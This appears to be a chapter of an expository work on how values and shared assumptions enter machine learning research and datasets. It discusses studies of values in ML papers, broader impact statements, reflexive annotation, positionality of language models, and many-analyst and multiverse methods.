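In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied machine learning as a whole rather than datasets alone. They took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each expressed. Their list of values began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work. They added others as they read and merged similar ones, ending with 59.

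Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team had looked for ethical principles from the start.

The team also scored how each paper connected its work to the needs of society. Of the papers, 68% named no such need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% gave some explanation and 4% gave a rigorous one. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it without discussing it, and one discussed it.

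The high percentages are less striking than they look, because a paper counts towards a value's percentage if it expresses that value even once. The team labelled about 35 sentences per paper. If a value appeared in a random 5% of sentences, it would turn up at least once in about 83% of papers of that length. The figures show that a value is common, but not that it dominates. The exact numbers also deserve little weight. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports different figures for the 100 papers, with performance at 87% and novelty at 63%, though the same six values rank highest.

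Highly cited papers aren't typical of the field. In the 2018–19 group, 55% had an author from a company, compared with 30% of all 2019 papers at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS, according to a count that Birhane and colleagues cite. They chose influential papers because these show newcomers what the field rewards. Neither this study nor the one on vision datasets covers anything published after 2020, so both describe the field as it was then.

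### Epistemic and social values

Epistemic values are those that are supposed to serve truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Social values concern how people should live and who should benefit. Birhane and colleagues cover both kinds by defining a value as any property considered desirable in a given type of thing, such as speed in an antelope.

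Under that definition, finding values in machine learning papers doesn't show that the papers conceal social ones. Performance looks much like Kuhn's accuracy, and generalization looks like scope. Physicists praise accuracy too, and few people would see this as a sign of hidden politics. The praise is also explicit, so it fails the working test's second condition, that an assumption be unstated. Any hidden values must lie in what the papers omit or in how researchers put the praised values into practice.

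Birhane and colleagues make their best case on the second point. They found that authors consistently measured performance by averaging over test examples with equal weight, and didn't discuss this choice. Suppose a medical test set has 950 scans from a city hospital and 50 from a rural clinic. Model X is right on 96% of the city scans and 60% of the rural ones, while model Y is right on 93% of both. X scores higher if accuracy is averaged over scans (94.2% to 93%), but Y scores higher if it is averaged over the two sites (93% to 78%).

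Both averages are reasonable. The first suits someone who expects patients in the same proportions and wants the fewest errors overall, while the second suits someone who wants a model that works at both sites. Fairness researchers have proposed many alternatives to the usual average, so a competent person could have chosen differently, and doing so can change which model counts as better. Equal weighting therefore meets all four conditions of the test, at least for the influential papers in the sample.

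"Performance" falls between the two kinds of value. When researchers write that their model outperforms earlier ones, they are reporting that it got more answers right on a certain test, which anyone can check. They are also implying that the improvement is worth having, which depends on what people need. In physics, greater accuracy usually counts in favour of a theory. A more accurate image classifier may not teach anyone much about the world, but it is a better tool for a job that somebody chose.

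The case about efficiency is weaker. Although 84% of the papers praised efficiency, only 15% praised methods for needing few resources. Birhane and colleagues conclude that authors mainly want efficiency in order to build larger models, which favours companies that can already afford them. But one of their own examples describes an image model with 8.4 times fewer parameters than its best rival and 6.1 times the speed. A small laboratory with a single graphics card could use such a model too. Finding out who gained more would require studying who used these methods and for what. The team's wider claim, that the field defines its values in ways that concentrate power, needs the same kind of evidence. The team found that the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47% between the two periods, which fits the claim but doesn't show that the values caused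 the rise.

### Page limits and impact statements

Conferences limit the length of papers, so some omissions may reflect a lack of space. An author who cut a paragraph on misuse may still have worried about it. Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because the limits force authors to decide what matters most. What authors keep is good evidence of their priorities, or of what they think reviewers want, but much weaker evidence of what they believe.

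Lack of space explains less of what Scheuerman and colleagues found, because they also checked websites and slides, and many dataset makers had room to describe their equipment. One paper on a face dataset listed 15 cameras, 18 flashes and the Linux computers that controlled them, which took more space than a sentence about pay or consent would have.

A rule that NeurIPS introduced in 2020 came close to testing the page-limit explanation. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, which didn't count towards the limit. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898. About 90% of papers included a real attempt, as did 75% of theoretical papers, even though their authors could simply write that the question didn't apply. But the average statement was only 169 words long. Words for "positive" appeared more often than words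 for "negative", though the researchers call this a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

The requirement and the free space were introduced together, so the results can't show which of them led people to write. But few authors used much of the space, so the page limit probably wasn't the main reason why authors had been silent before. Longer statements were possible, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words.

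Researchers who had to list the harms of their own work in broader impact statements mostly named problems that their field was already discussing. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. According to Ashurst and colleagues, bias came up in 24% of the sample and privacy in 19%, but labour in only 6%. Requiring researchers to write about harm won't necessarily help them notice a harm that nobody around them mentions.

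Conferences have since changed their rules several times. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. For 2025, NeurIPS said authors didn't need a separate section but should still consider negative effects. It also said it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, in guidance reproduced in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). In its 2026 instructions for reviewing papers on datasets and evaluations, NeurIPS adds that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that reviewers should reward candour. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" and explains that it briefly discusses one benefit and no negative effects.

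ICML required an impact statement in 2026 and, like NeurIPS in 2020, didn't count it toward the page limit. For papers whose consequences are already well known, ICML offered a ready-made sentence stating that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That sentence is not enough for papers that use copyrighted material in their datasets, because ICML asks their authors to address this in the statement.

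The change most relevant to datasets came from language processing. The EMNLP conference now publishes authors' completed checklists with their papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The checklists ask how authors collected and annotated their data, so readers can see the answers even if they didn't fit in the main text.

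These rules make it harder to repeat the earlier counts. An analyst who compared ICML papers from 2019 and 2026 would find that far fewer of the 2026 papers omitted consequences, even if researchers' priorities hadn't changed. The codebook would have to record whether a statement contains anything specific to the paper.

### Counting values by computer

Birhane and colleagues spent more than a year on 100 papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used a computer to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They first read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, integrity, benefit to society and usability. Two team members labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and the team then built lists of words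 that signal each value.

They measured the word lists' accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that express the value with the share of sentences expressing the value that the list flags. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.71 means that about three in ten flags are wrong and the list misses about three in ten real cases. The word lists beat prompted language models on at least five of the ten values, though newer models might do better.

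Birhane and colleagues had tried something similar with much less success. They trained simple classifiers on sentences they had labelled themselves, and most scored around 0.5 or lower. The classifiers for performance did well because authors describe performance in a few standard words, such as "accurate" and "errors". The score for the value of unifying ideas was 0. The team concluded that automatic labelling skews results towards values that are easy to spot.

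The two findings are compatible. Jiang and colleagues used ten broad values instead of dozens of narrow ones, and they worked with abstracts, where authors rely on stock phrases such as "propose a technique", which signals novelty. But some of their lists are more accurate than others, so comparing one value across fields is safer than comparing two values. They also tested the lists on only about 310 sentences, which may include few examples of the rarer values.

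The choice of values is a bigger limitation. Jiang and colleagues drew their ten values from abstracts they read, so their list couldn't include a value that no abstract mentioned. Birhane and colleagues could report that justice was missing because they took that value from outside the papers. A computer can count a known value in far more papers than people could read, but only after someone has thought of that value.

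The large study has the advantage of covering 32 subfields. It found that computer vision papers stress performance, generalizability and novelty, while computer architecture papers stress efficiency and performance. Papers in human-computer interaction and other interdisciplinary fields mention openness more often than papers in traditional computer science, and novelty and efficiency less often. Researchers can therefore work with computers without sharing the priorities of computer vision. As Harding's argument predicts, values are easier to see where communities differ. A value that all 32 subfields took for granted would not stand out in this comparison.

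The trends are harder to interpret. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that authors learned to express their values more clearly. Longer abstracts or the spread of fashionable phrases would produce the same result, even if researchers still cared about the same things.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the scheme. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which compares how research communities write, uses its ten values and labelled sentences. Reusing the scheme makes studies easier to compare, but later studies will also leave out any value missing from the original list unless someone adds it.

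### Agreement among the readers

Critics of datasets who label sentences need a way to tell whether their labels are right, just as dataset makers do. Birhane and colleagues had two people label 40% of the papers. The pairs agreed 87.0% of the time when labelling sentences, but this figure is inflated because most of the 75 values that the team used before merging are absent from any given sentence. Their kappa for the values in each paper was only 0.45. The pairs agreed better on whether a paper addressed social needs (0.60) and possible harm (0.79), and all of them accepted the final list of values.

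Scheuerman and colleagues decided against a formal measure of agreement between coders. One of them did most of the coding, each checked five random datasets coded by each of the others, and they discussed their disagreements. They argue that coding required an understanding of how people make vision datasets, and that individual cases were open to dispute. This is reasonable for themes such as impartiality, but less convincing for whether a paper mentions pay, which two people could easily have recorded separately. They released their coding files as the *Computer Vision Values Dataset* (2021), so anyone can check them.

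Harding would consider agreement within a team a weak check, because readers who share a belief tend to label sentences alike. Birhane and colleagues, however, argue that their team's mixed make-up minimised personal and disciplinary bias. The team was multi-racial and multi-gender, and included people engaged with machine learning, philosophy, critical theory and community organising. They also published a reflexivity statement in which they describe their backgrounds, acknowledge the advantages of working at wealthy Western universities and accept that other readers might have found somewhat different values.

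The reply is partly convincing. A philosopher and an engineer are likely to catch different mistakes, and readers can use the statement to work out where to look for others. But Harding warned against settling for variety among the people in the laboratory, and these six differed more in background than in aims. They write that they are challenging "the cloak of objectivity", and nobody on the team seems to have had the job of defending the field. They admit in their statement that they probably take some things for granted, but readers can't learn from such an admission what those things are.

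Outside readers could find some of them, because the team also published its annotations. A few slips are visible without any special perspective. For example, the team labelled one sentence as expressing the value of simplicity, when it explains that the lower layers of a network detect simple features. The team's interpretation of efficiency would be more interesting to test. The team could give the same sentences to the papers' authors and to engineers at poorly funded laboratories, and ask them what each sentence presents as good and who would benefit. If the engineers saw mainly a chance to run models they couldn't otherwise afford, the team would have to reconsider its reading, even if its own members had agreed closely.

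## Asking annotators and dataset builders to state their position

Birhane and colleagues published one statement about their backgrounds for their whole study, so readers can't tell which of the team's labels a given background affected. Arzberger and colleagues instead had annotators judge short texts and name, passage by passage, the parts of their background that had shaped the judgment. The researchers call this reflexive annotating and propose it for alignment data, the human judgments that companies use to train language models to act in line with human values.

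### A labelling task with reasons attached

The researchers recruited 30 crowdworkers on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and changed their filters between rounds to get a wider mix of people. Fourteen were men, 13 were women and 3 were non-binary; 17 were White and 10 were Black. Each worker went through three stages:

1. The worker entered their ethnicity, gender and ability, which covers disability.
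2. The worker noted good and bad effects that these had had on their life, for example at work or in education.
3. The worker read two short texts and rated how fair each one was. They then returned to the texts, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and dragged one or more labels onto each passage, such as "gender", "class" or "native language". They also wrote a short reason. The page offered 11 labels, and workers could add their own.

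The stages follow a worksheet that social scientists use to examine their own position. The researchers deliberately put plenty to object to in the two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. Five of the workers later gave hour-long interviews.

Workers drew on different parts of their background for different texts. One Black woman chose gender for the job advertisement because it mentioned a mostly male executive team. She chose ethnicity for the beauty product because she thought the text presupposed that non-white skin is inferior. A fixed demographic profile would have been the same for both judgments. Other workers imagined situations they had never been in. One man said he had never faced discrimination in hiring but could easily put himself in the place of someone who had.

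Some workers also admitted what they didn't know. A White man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. A few changed their minds. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and would exclude people who had learned the language well later in life.

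The written reasons were often more informative than the labels. One woman objected that a luxury product would make people on low incomes feel excluded, and also mentioned the pressure on women to look perfect. She labelled the passage only "gender", so a dataset that kept only the labels would lose her point about income.

These examples show that some workers can give useful reasons, but they don't show that the questions about identity prompted those reasons. Everyone answered those questions before rating the texts, and after two stages spent thinking about gender and ethnicity, workers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Workers also read the texts twice, and might have noticed the line about native speakers just by rereading. Arzberger and colleagues don't report how many people changed their minds.

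An experiment with three randomly chosen groups of annotators would help show whether they need to state their position. The first group would only rate the texts, the second would also reread them and give reasons, and the third would do all of this and state their position. If the third group noticed nothing that the second had missed, dataset makers could ask annotators for reasons without asking about their identities.

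### Time and distress

Workers took an average of 32 minutes for two texts (range 10 to 67) and earned £9 an hour, or about £4.80 per worker. At 16 minutes each, the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset would take about 62,000 hours and cost about £560,000. The true figure would be lower because workers wouldn't need to repeat the first two stages for every item. Arzberger and colleagues suggest merging those stages and saving the method for difficult or high-stakes judgments.

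The task could also be upsetting. One man said that remembering his childhood made him a little emotional, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable until she heard that Prolific wouldn't share her data. Her worry was reasonable, because a few personal details can identify someone even without a name. Some workers wrote almost nothing, and one worker's entire reason was "Women." The researchers interpret these short answers as workers deciding to hold back, but haste or confusion could also explain them. The researchers interviewed only five people, all volunteers.

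Nobody trained a model on the results, so it isn't known whether the reasons would improve a model. They could still help someone checking disputed labels. For example, a written reason from annotator C would have given the manager cause to look into the in-group word before dropping C.

### Principles, datasheets and statements

In *Ethical data curation for AI*, Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan (2021) ask dataset builders for similar openness. They draw four principles from feminist epistemology and critical theories of race: builders should find out whose perspectives their data contain, recognise that their choices help create the concepts they record, examine the theories behind their categories, and include knowledge that is usually left out. They also ask builders to take an "activist stance".

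The third principle would have been useful for ImageNet because it directs attention to the theory that a photograph can show what kind of person someone is. But a builder has to suspect there is a theory before examining it, and the principles include no procedure for finding one. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommends involving people whom a system might affect in designing, curating and testing it, a step that is easier to check. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) adapts seven earlier data science principles to AI and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent.

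Mehner, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) built a dataset on an openly stated theory in *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output*. They derived norms from standpoint theory and Haraway's work, including that a model should disclose its perspective and not claim to be neutral. They then wrote prompts to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version followed these norms. The database contains 16,720 prompts and answers from 2024.

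Some prompts are open questions, such as "What is your standpoint?" and "Are your answers neutral?" Others test for stereotypes. In one test, the model sorts words under two letters. A might stand for "female" and "emotional", and B for "male" and "rational". The researchers then swap the pairs, so that A stands for "female" and "rational". If the model makes more mistakes after the swap, it probably associates women with emotion. Psychologists usually measure people's response times in such a test, but a model's response times depend on too many other things, so the team proposed counting errors.

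Mehner and colleagues also state their own position, as White women who grew up mainly in Germany. Readers can't do much with this, because the team doesn't explain which prompts someone else might have written differently. The stated theory is more useful, because it explains why the tests include non-binary people and lets readers who prefer another account of fairness see which norms to replace. The team names one alternative, a list of six moral values for designing AI.

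Asking a model for its standpoint is a weaker test. GPT-4o may answer that it reflects mostly Western text because it has learned that sentence, and even a true answer might reveal nothing about how it treats women. Researchers could check such answers against the stereotype tests, since the database contains both. Mehner and colleagues acknowledge that a model has a standpoint only in a metaphorical sense. They also assume that everyone who knows anything has a standpoint. In Harding's work people have to achieve one, so Mehner and colleagues are describing something closer to a position, both in themselves and in GPT-4o.

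Datasheets and positionality statements are now common ways to make such disclosures. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains how its makers chose and processed the data. A positionality statement describes a researcher's relationship to the subject, participants and setting of a study. Users could have learned about the undocumented processing of the MRI scans described earlier from a good datasheet, but not from a description of the researchers' backgrounds. A datasheet can still name a source, such as WordNet, without mentioning the assumption behind choosing it.

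Ludovico Giacomo Conti and Peter Seele proposed in 2025 that programmers state their assumptions and political biases, so that a finished AI system could come with a positionality statement for its users. In *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues note that this proposal concentrates on biases that the creators can report about themselves or derive from the system.

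### What dataset curators found difficult

Dataset builders may know about a problem and still be unable to fix it. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset meant to be fair. Most worked at universities, and 19 were in North America.

Most of the obstacles in the interviews were ones the curators knew well, though one curator described the difficulty of noticing one's own assumptions as "stuff we swim in". Two curators objected that medical data had only two gender categories, and one explained that the healthcare system recorded no others. Some companies that supply annotators refused to reveal who the annotators were or exactly what they earned. In some countries it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their lives that could affect their labels. Money was a problem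 at every stage, and even an offer of $75 or $100 an hour didn't attract enough medical experts to label X-rays and other scans.

A curator who reluctantly uses two gender categories can explain the choice in a datasheet, so it needn't be a hidden value, but the categories remain in the data. Asking the curator to reflect harder would achieve little, because the solution depends on hospitals, employers or funders.

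Openness can also count against a dataset in review. Curators who wanted to preserve disagreement among annotators said that reviewers might still ask for agreement scores and take low ones as a sign of poor data. This gives curators a reason to settle disagreements quietly before submitting a paper. Reviewers who want honest statements have to accept some that make a dataset look worse.

Zhao and colleagues point out that documents such as datasheets can miss decisions and trade-offs made before or during data collection. They suggest pre-registration, in which curators publish their plans and reasons before collecting data, as some social scientists do before an experiment. They also recommend reporting the ideal categories alongside the ones the curators actually used. Readers could then see what changed. Neither record would include choices the curators didn't realise they were making.

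Working on a dataset with photographs from many parts of the world helped one curator notice that many of ImageNet's stoves looked clean and new because the pictures came from shops. This could happen without anyone intending it, because people usually put pictures of stoves on the web to sell them. A statement by ImageNet's makers about their backgrounds would probably not have mentioned this pattern.

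### Bias and positionality in language models

Murray-Rust and colleagues extend the idea of a stated position from people to language models. They argue that something can only be biased relative to a standard, and that people often don't say which standard they mean. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, and a model writes 100 stories about nurses there, 80 of them about women. The model overrepresents women compared with an equal split, but underrepresents them compared with the country's actual nurses. Which way the model is biased depends on the standard chosen, and that choice depends on what the stories are for.

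Much of what people ask chatbots may have no obvious standard for a correct answer. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a parent, any useful answer puts some weight on family duty and some on independence, and there is no agreed balance between them. Murray-Rust and colleagues would ask where the answer comes from. They use "positionality" for the located position behind it, one that somebody can own and others can dispute. They use the word because users often treat a model's output as speech and give it more credit than it deserves, not because they think models are people or accountable speakers.

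On their account, a model's position builds up in layers. At each layer they separate the people who shape it, the behaviour those people intend and what actually happens:

| Layer | Who shapes it | What they intend | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing texts | Authors, most of them unaware of the model | Each author's own purpose | A model repeats satire as fact |
| Training corpus | People who choose sources and filters | Rules about what to include | A filter against harmful text removes dialect, as with C4 |
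| Fine-tuning | Annotators, safety teams | Written principles for the model | The model departs from the principles |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Companies that deploy the model | A certain identity, style and set of values | The model's earlier tendencies persist under the new role |
| Application | Interface designers | A helpful, trustworthy presentation | Users rely on confident wording whether or not it is accurate |
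| Conversation | The user | A requested role or opinion | The model's stance drifts |

The table helps locate where a problem entered. If a chatbot misreads African American English, for example, the cause could be a filter, an annotator or an instruction from the company that deployed it, and each needs a different remedy. The last two columns are easy to test because researchers can compare what a company promised with what its model does.

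That comparison itself measures bias, with the company's intention as the standard. The claim that people give models too much credit also needs a standard for how much credit would be right. So positionality doesn't replace bias as completely as Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest. Sap and colleagues used an explicit standard when they measured how often a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in two dialects, and their result gave engineers an error to reduce. Asking where the classifier "speaks from" would not have produced that figure, though it might have led someone to ask why the annotators saw the tweets without their context. *From Bias to Positionality* reports no experiment testing whether asking about positionality finds problems that ordinary audits miss.

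Disclosure is also uneven across the layers. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that statements about a system's creators mostly concern people with less power, such as annotators, while the companies that sell models describe themselves by general virtues and corporate values. Companies also usually keep their system prompts secret.

### A view from everywhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues were partly replying to a more hopeful proposal in Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026), that language models might offer a "view from everywhere". The proposal starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics reply that nobody can forget who they are. A model has no such identity to forget. It has learned from the writing of both rich and poor people, and it loses nothing if taxes rise. Neuman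 suggests that a model might reach impartiality by combining identities, whereas Rawls tried to remove them.

Neuman's paper is much more cautious than its slogan. Neuman acknowledges that the written record isn't a fair sample of humanity and that marginalised groups may appear in it mainly as outsiders describe them. Neuman also lists three less flattering explanations for why a model sounds impartial. It might be averaging the opinions in its data, repeating the views of educated English-speaking professionals, or using phrases that its developers rewarded.

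To tell these apart, Neuman proposes several tests. In one, researchers describe invented groups, such as Orins and Taves, with given incomes and numbers, and ask a model to choose a policy. They then change only the groups' names to familiar ones, such as Black and White. If the choice changes, the model is responding to the names as well as the facts. Passing this test would show that a model treats groups consistently. Researchers could also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The abstract promises data on moral dilemmas, but the paper contains only the plan.

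It would still need a principle of justice. Suppose 90 Orins and 10 Taves must choose between two policies. Under the first, each Orin gets 10 units of income and each Tave gets 2. Under the second, each Orin gets 8 and each Tave gets 6. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of these people and wants the highest expected income will choose the first policy, which averages 9.2 units per person, over the second, which averages 7.8. Someone who wants the worst-off to have as much as possible will choose the second. Neither chooser knows which group they will belong to, so not knowing doesn't settle the question. Neuman makes the same point using the example of the economist John Harsanyi, who reached a utilitarian conclusion from a similar starting point.

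Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the supposed "everywhere" comes from a particular corpus, group of raters and set of company rules. They call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman concedes most of the facts behind this reply, so they mainly disagree about whether a model is more impartial because it has no personal stake. Having no stake removes one source of partiality, but the company that trains the model has its own interests, and the model's learned preferences can still affect its answers.

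The study behind Community Alignment supports a modest version of Neuman's idea. The models had a fairly narrow outlook by default but gave more varied answers on request, so a model can describe many outlooks. The people who hold those outlooks should judge whether it describes them accurately, and Neuman agrees that they must be able to correct it. Neuman adds that a government can't consult a community by asking a model what its members would say.

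### What people can't declare

One worker in the reflexive annotation study highlighted a line in the job advertisement about women's input. She explained in an interview that she approved of it but hadn't written this down because she thought it was obvious. People have less reason to mention a belief when it seems obvious, and a belief that everyone around them shares will seem especially obvious. The interview brought out this worker's belief, but an interviewer who found it equally obvious might not have asked.

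People can report only the limits they know about. Annotator A, who misread the in-group word, might have written that the post used unfamiliar slang, and the manager could then have looked for someone who knew it. But if A and B were both sure the word was an insult, they would have given the same label and the same reason, and the manager would have been even more confident in the mistake. Harding's objection to ordinary checks therefore applies equally to self-reports.

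Harding also holds that the most critical study of a community's beliefs has to start from the lives of people the community has marginalised. Reflexive annotating includes some of these people, but has them examine themselves. Arzberger and colleagues chose the texts, supplied a definition of fairness and wrote the list of labels. A worker who thought the secretary's job was unfair because of its hours could have said so, but the researchers would then have asked which part of the worker's identity had shaped that view. The researchers tested early versions on doctoral students in design and computer science. In their positionality statement, they acknowledge that none of the team depends on crowdwork for a living. People who do might have started with a different question, such as whether £9 an hour is enough pay for describing their disability.

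The same paper is inconsistent about what Harding wanted. Its background section describes strong objectivity as treating objectivity as an obstacle, but Harding's complaint was that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak. Arzberger and colleagues come closer to her view later, when they write that making subjectivity visible strengthens objectivity. The difference affects what a dataset maker does with a worker's reason for a label. If objectivity were only an obstacle, a sincere account of the worker's experience would be enough to justify the label. On Harding's view, the account is evidence that other people should test. Sincerity alone is a poor standard because the annotators with racist beliefs in the earlier toxicity study could also have given sincere reasons.

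Dataset makers could follow Harding more closely by asking annotators about the makers' assumptions as well as the annotators' own. If the client in Sofia had stated its position, it would probably not have mentioned that its list of ethnicities had no Middle Eastern option. The refugees who labelled the faces could easily have pointed this out if the form had asked what was missing and they had known that an honest answer wouldn't lose them the next job.

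## Which procedures detect shared assumptions, and who counts as an outsider

A procedure can expose an assumption only if it changes something that depends on that assumption, so anyone looking for shared assumptions needs to know what each procedure changes and what it keeps the same. For example, dataset makers change who gets to criticise the dataset when they ask annotators what is wrong with a form, but asking annotators about their backgrounds changes only what the annotators say about themselves.

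### What each procedure changes

The usual check, annotator agreement, compares people from one pool who had the same instructions. Researchers have tried at least seven further ways to look for shared assumptions. The last column of the table shows whether each one could have found none.

| Procedure | What it changes | What it can expose | What it leaves fixed | Could it have come back empty? |
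|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect | The information that comes with each tweet | Labels that depend on missing context | The tweets, the question and the list of labels | Yes, if the labels had stayed the same |
| Re-labelling a dataset with people from other backgrounds | The people | Labels that depend on the first annotators' values or knowledge | The items, the question and the list of labels | Yes. In the chatbot study, neither age nor gender mattered on its own |
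| Tracing the history of ImageNet's categories | The period under study | Choices that later users took for granted | Whether another choice would have worked better | Hardly, because people could have made almost any dataset differently |
| Training a web filter on different reference texts | The texts that stand for quality | What a filter's makers mean by quality | The benchmarks that decide which filter is best | Yes, if every set of texts had given similar results |
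| Building a benchmark on a different idea of ability | The questions and the scoring rule | A narrow definition of knowledge or ability | The new makers' own definition | Only partly, since requiring four right answers in a row lowers any imperfect score |
| Reading papers for the values they express | The values that readers look for | What a field praises and what it omits | Anything that neither the papers nor the codebook mentions | Partly. The papers might have discussed justice, but readers with a broad definition of "value" will always find some |
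| Asking annotators and makers to state their position | What people say about themselves | Limits that people already suspect | Beliefs that seem too obvious to mention | Yes, but an empty answer would prove little |

A procedure cannot detect a belief that affects only what the procedure leaves fixed. Researchers can address this by using several procedures on one dataset, as they have with ImageNet, though nobody planned it. The team that rebuilt ImageNet showed how much the agreement threshold mattered. Others relabelled its images and found that many had several correct labels. Historians and critics found that the dataset relied on a theory about what photographs can show. Each group was unlikely to find the faults that the others found.

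The last column matters because a procedure that nearly always reports a problem gives weak evidence when it reports one. Suppose half of all datasets contain a serious shared assumption, and a historian reports such an assumption in 95% of the datasets that have one but also in 90% of those that don't. The historian's report raises the probability that a dataset has one only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose researchers who re-label datasets report a problem in 60% of the affected datasets and 10% of the others. They miss more of the affected datasets, but their report raises the probability to 86%.

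Nobody has measured the real rates. The history of ImageNet is also more convincing than this example suggests, because ImageNet's own team tested the person categories separately and removed most of them. Researchers can use a history to choose which assumption to test, then test it by other means.

### Many teams, or every defensible choice

Psychologists and social scientists have two further procedures for testing how much a result depends on who produced it. One is the many-analyst study, in which several teams analyse the same data without consulting one another. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine didn't. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players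 ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31.

In a larger study, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (2022), Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' statistical models showed a significant reduction, about a sixth showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. Breznau and colleagues then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

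These studies give strong reason not to rely on a single analysis. But the teams differed only on matters that their fields already treated as open, such as which other factors to control for. In the red-card study, every team used skin-tone ratings that two people had made from photographs of the players. If those ratings were misleading, all 29 results would have shared the fault. A many-analyst study is a thorough version of the repetition that Harding describes, and like that repetition, it can't detect an assumption that everyone involved shares.

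Adding more teams helps expose an assumption only if some researchers in the field doubt it. If one researcher in 200 does, a study with 161 independent researchers, as many as Breznau's had, has about a 55% chance of including at least one doubter. Even then, readers may take that person's result for an outlier, much as the manager took annotator C for a poor worker.

Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). A single team lists every decision in an analysis and the defensible options for each, then runs all the combinations. Four decisions with three options each give 81 results. Readers can then see whether a finding holds in most of them or only in a few.

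Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern (2024) brought the method to machine learning in *One Model Many Scores*. They built models to predict who has public health coverage and varied how they designed and tested them. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how they tested it. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient test. The method improves on ordinary practice because engineers often make design and testing decisions without noting that they had a choice.

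Dataset makers could do the same with labels. With three agreement thresholds, two ways of merging answers and two lists of labels, they could build 12 versions of a toxic-language dataset. But if annotators saw every tweet without its context, all 12 versions would rest on the assumption that the words are enough to judge whether a tweet is toxic. A multiverse analysis can measure how much difference it makes to show annotators a tweet's likely dialect, but only after someone has thought of showing it.

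Forecasters can agree without being accurate. For *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) ran a machine-learning competition in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for American families, such as eviction and a child's school grades. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors, and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to what happened. The teams didn't necessarily share a mistake, because sensible forecasters all stay near the average when an outcome is hard to predict. But a reader who saw only how closely the teams agreed would have trusted their predictions far too much.

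### The bias paradox

All of these procedures assume that one account of the world can be less distorted than another. In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony pointed out that this assumption creates a problem for feminists who reject neutrality, which she called the bias paradox. If every view is partial, calling a sexist study partial doesn't criticise it. And people who complain that the ideal of impartiality secretly favours men seem to rely on that ideal themselves. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, quotes the paradox's central question: "how do we tell good bias from bad bias?"

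Part of the difficulty is that "bias" can mean either a systematic error or a preference. As Bueter notes, researchers can have values without making errors. A critic therefore has to show what a study got wrong, not just point to its author's politics.

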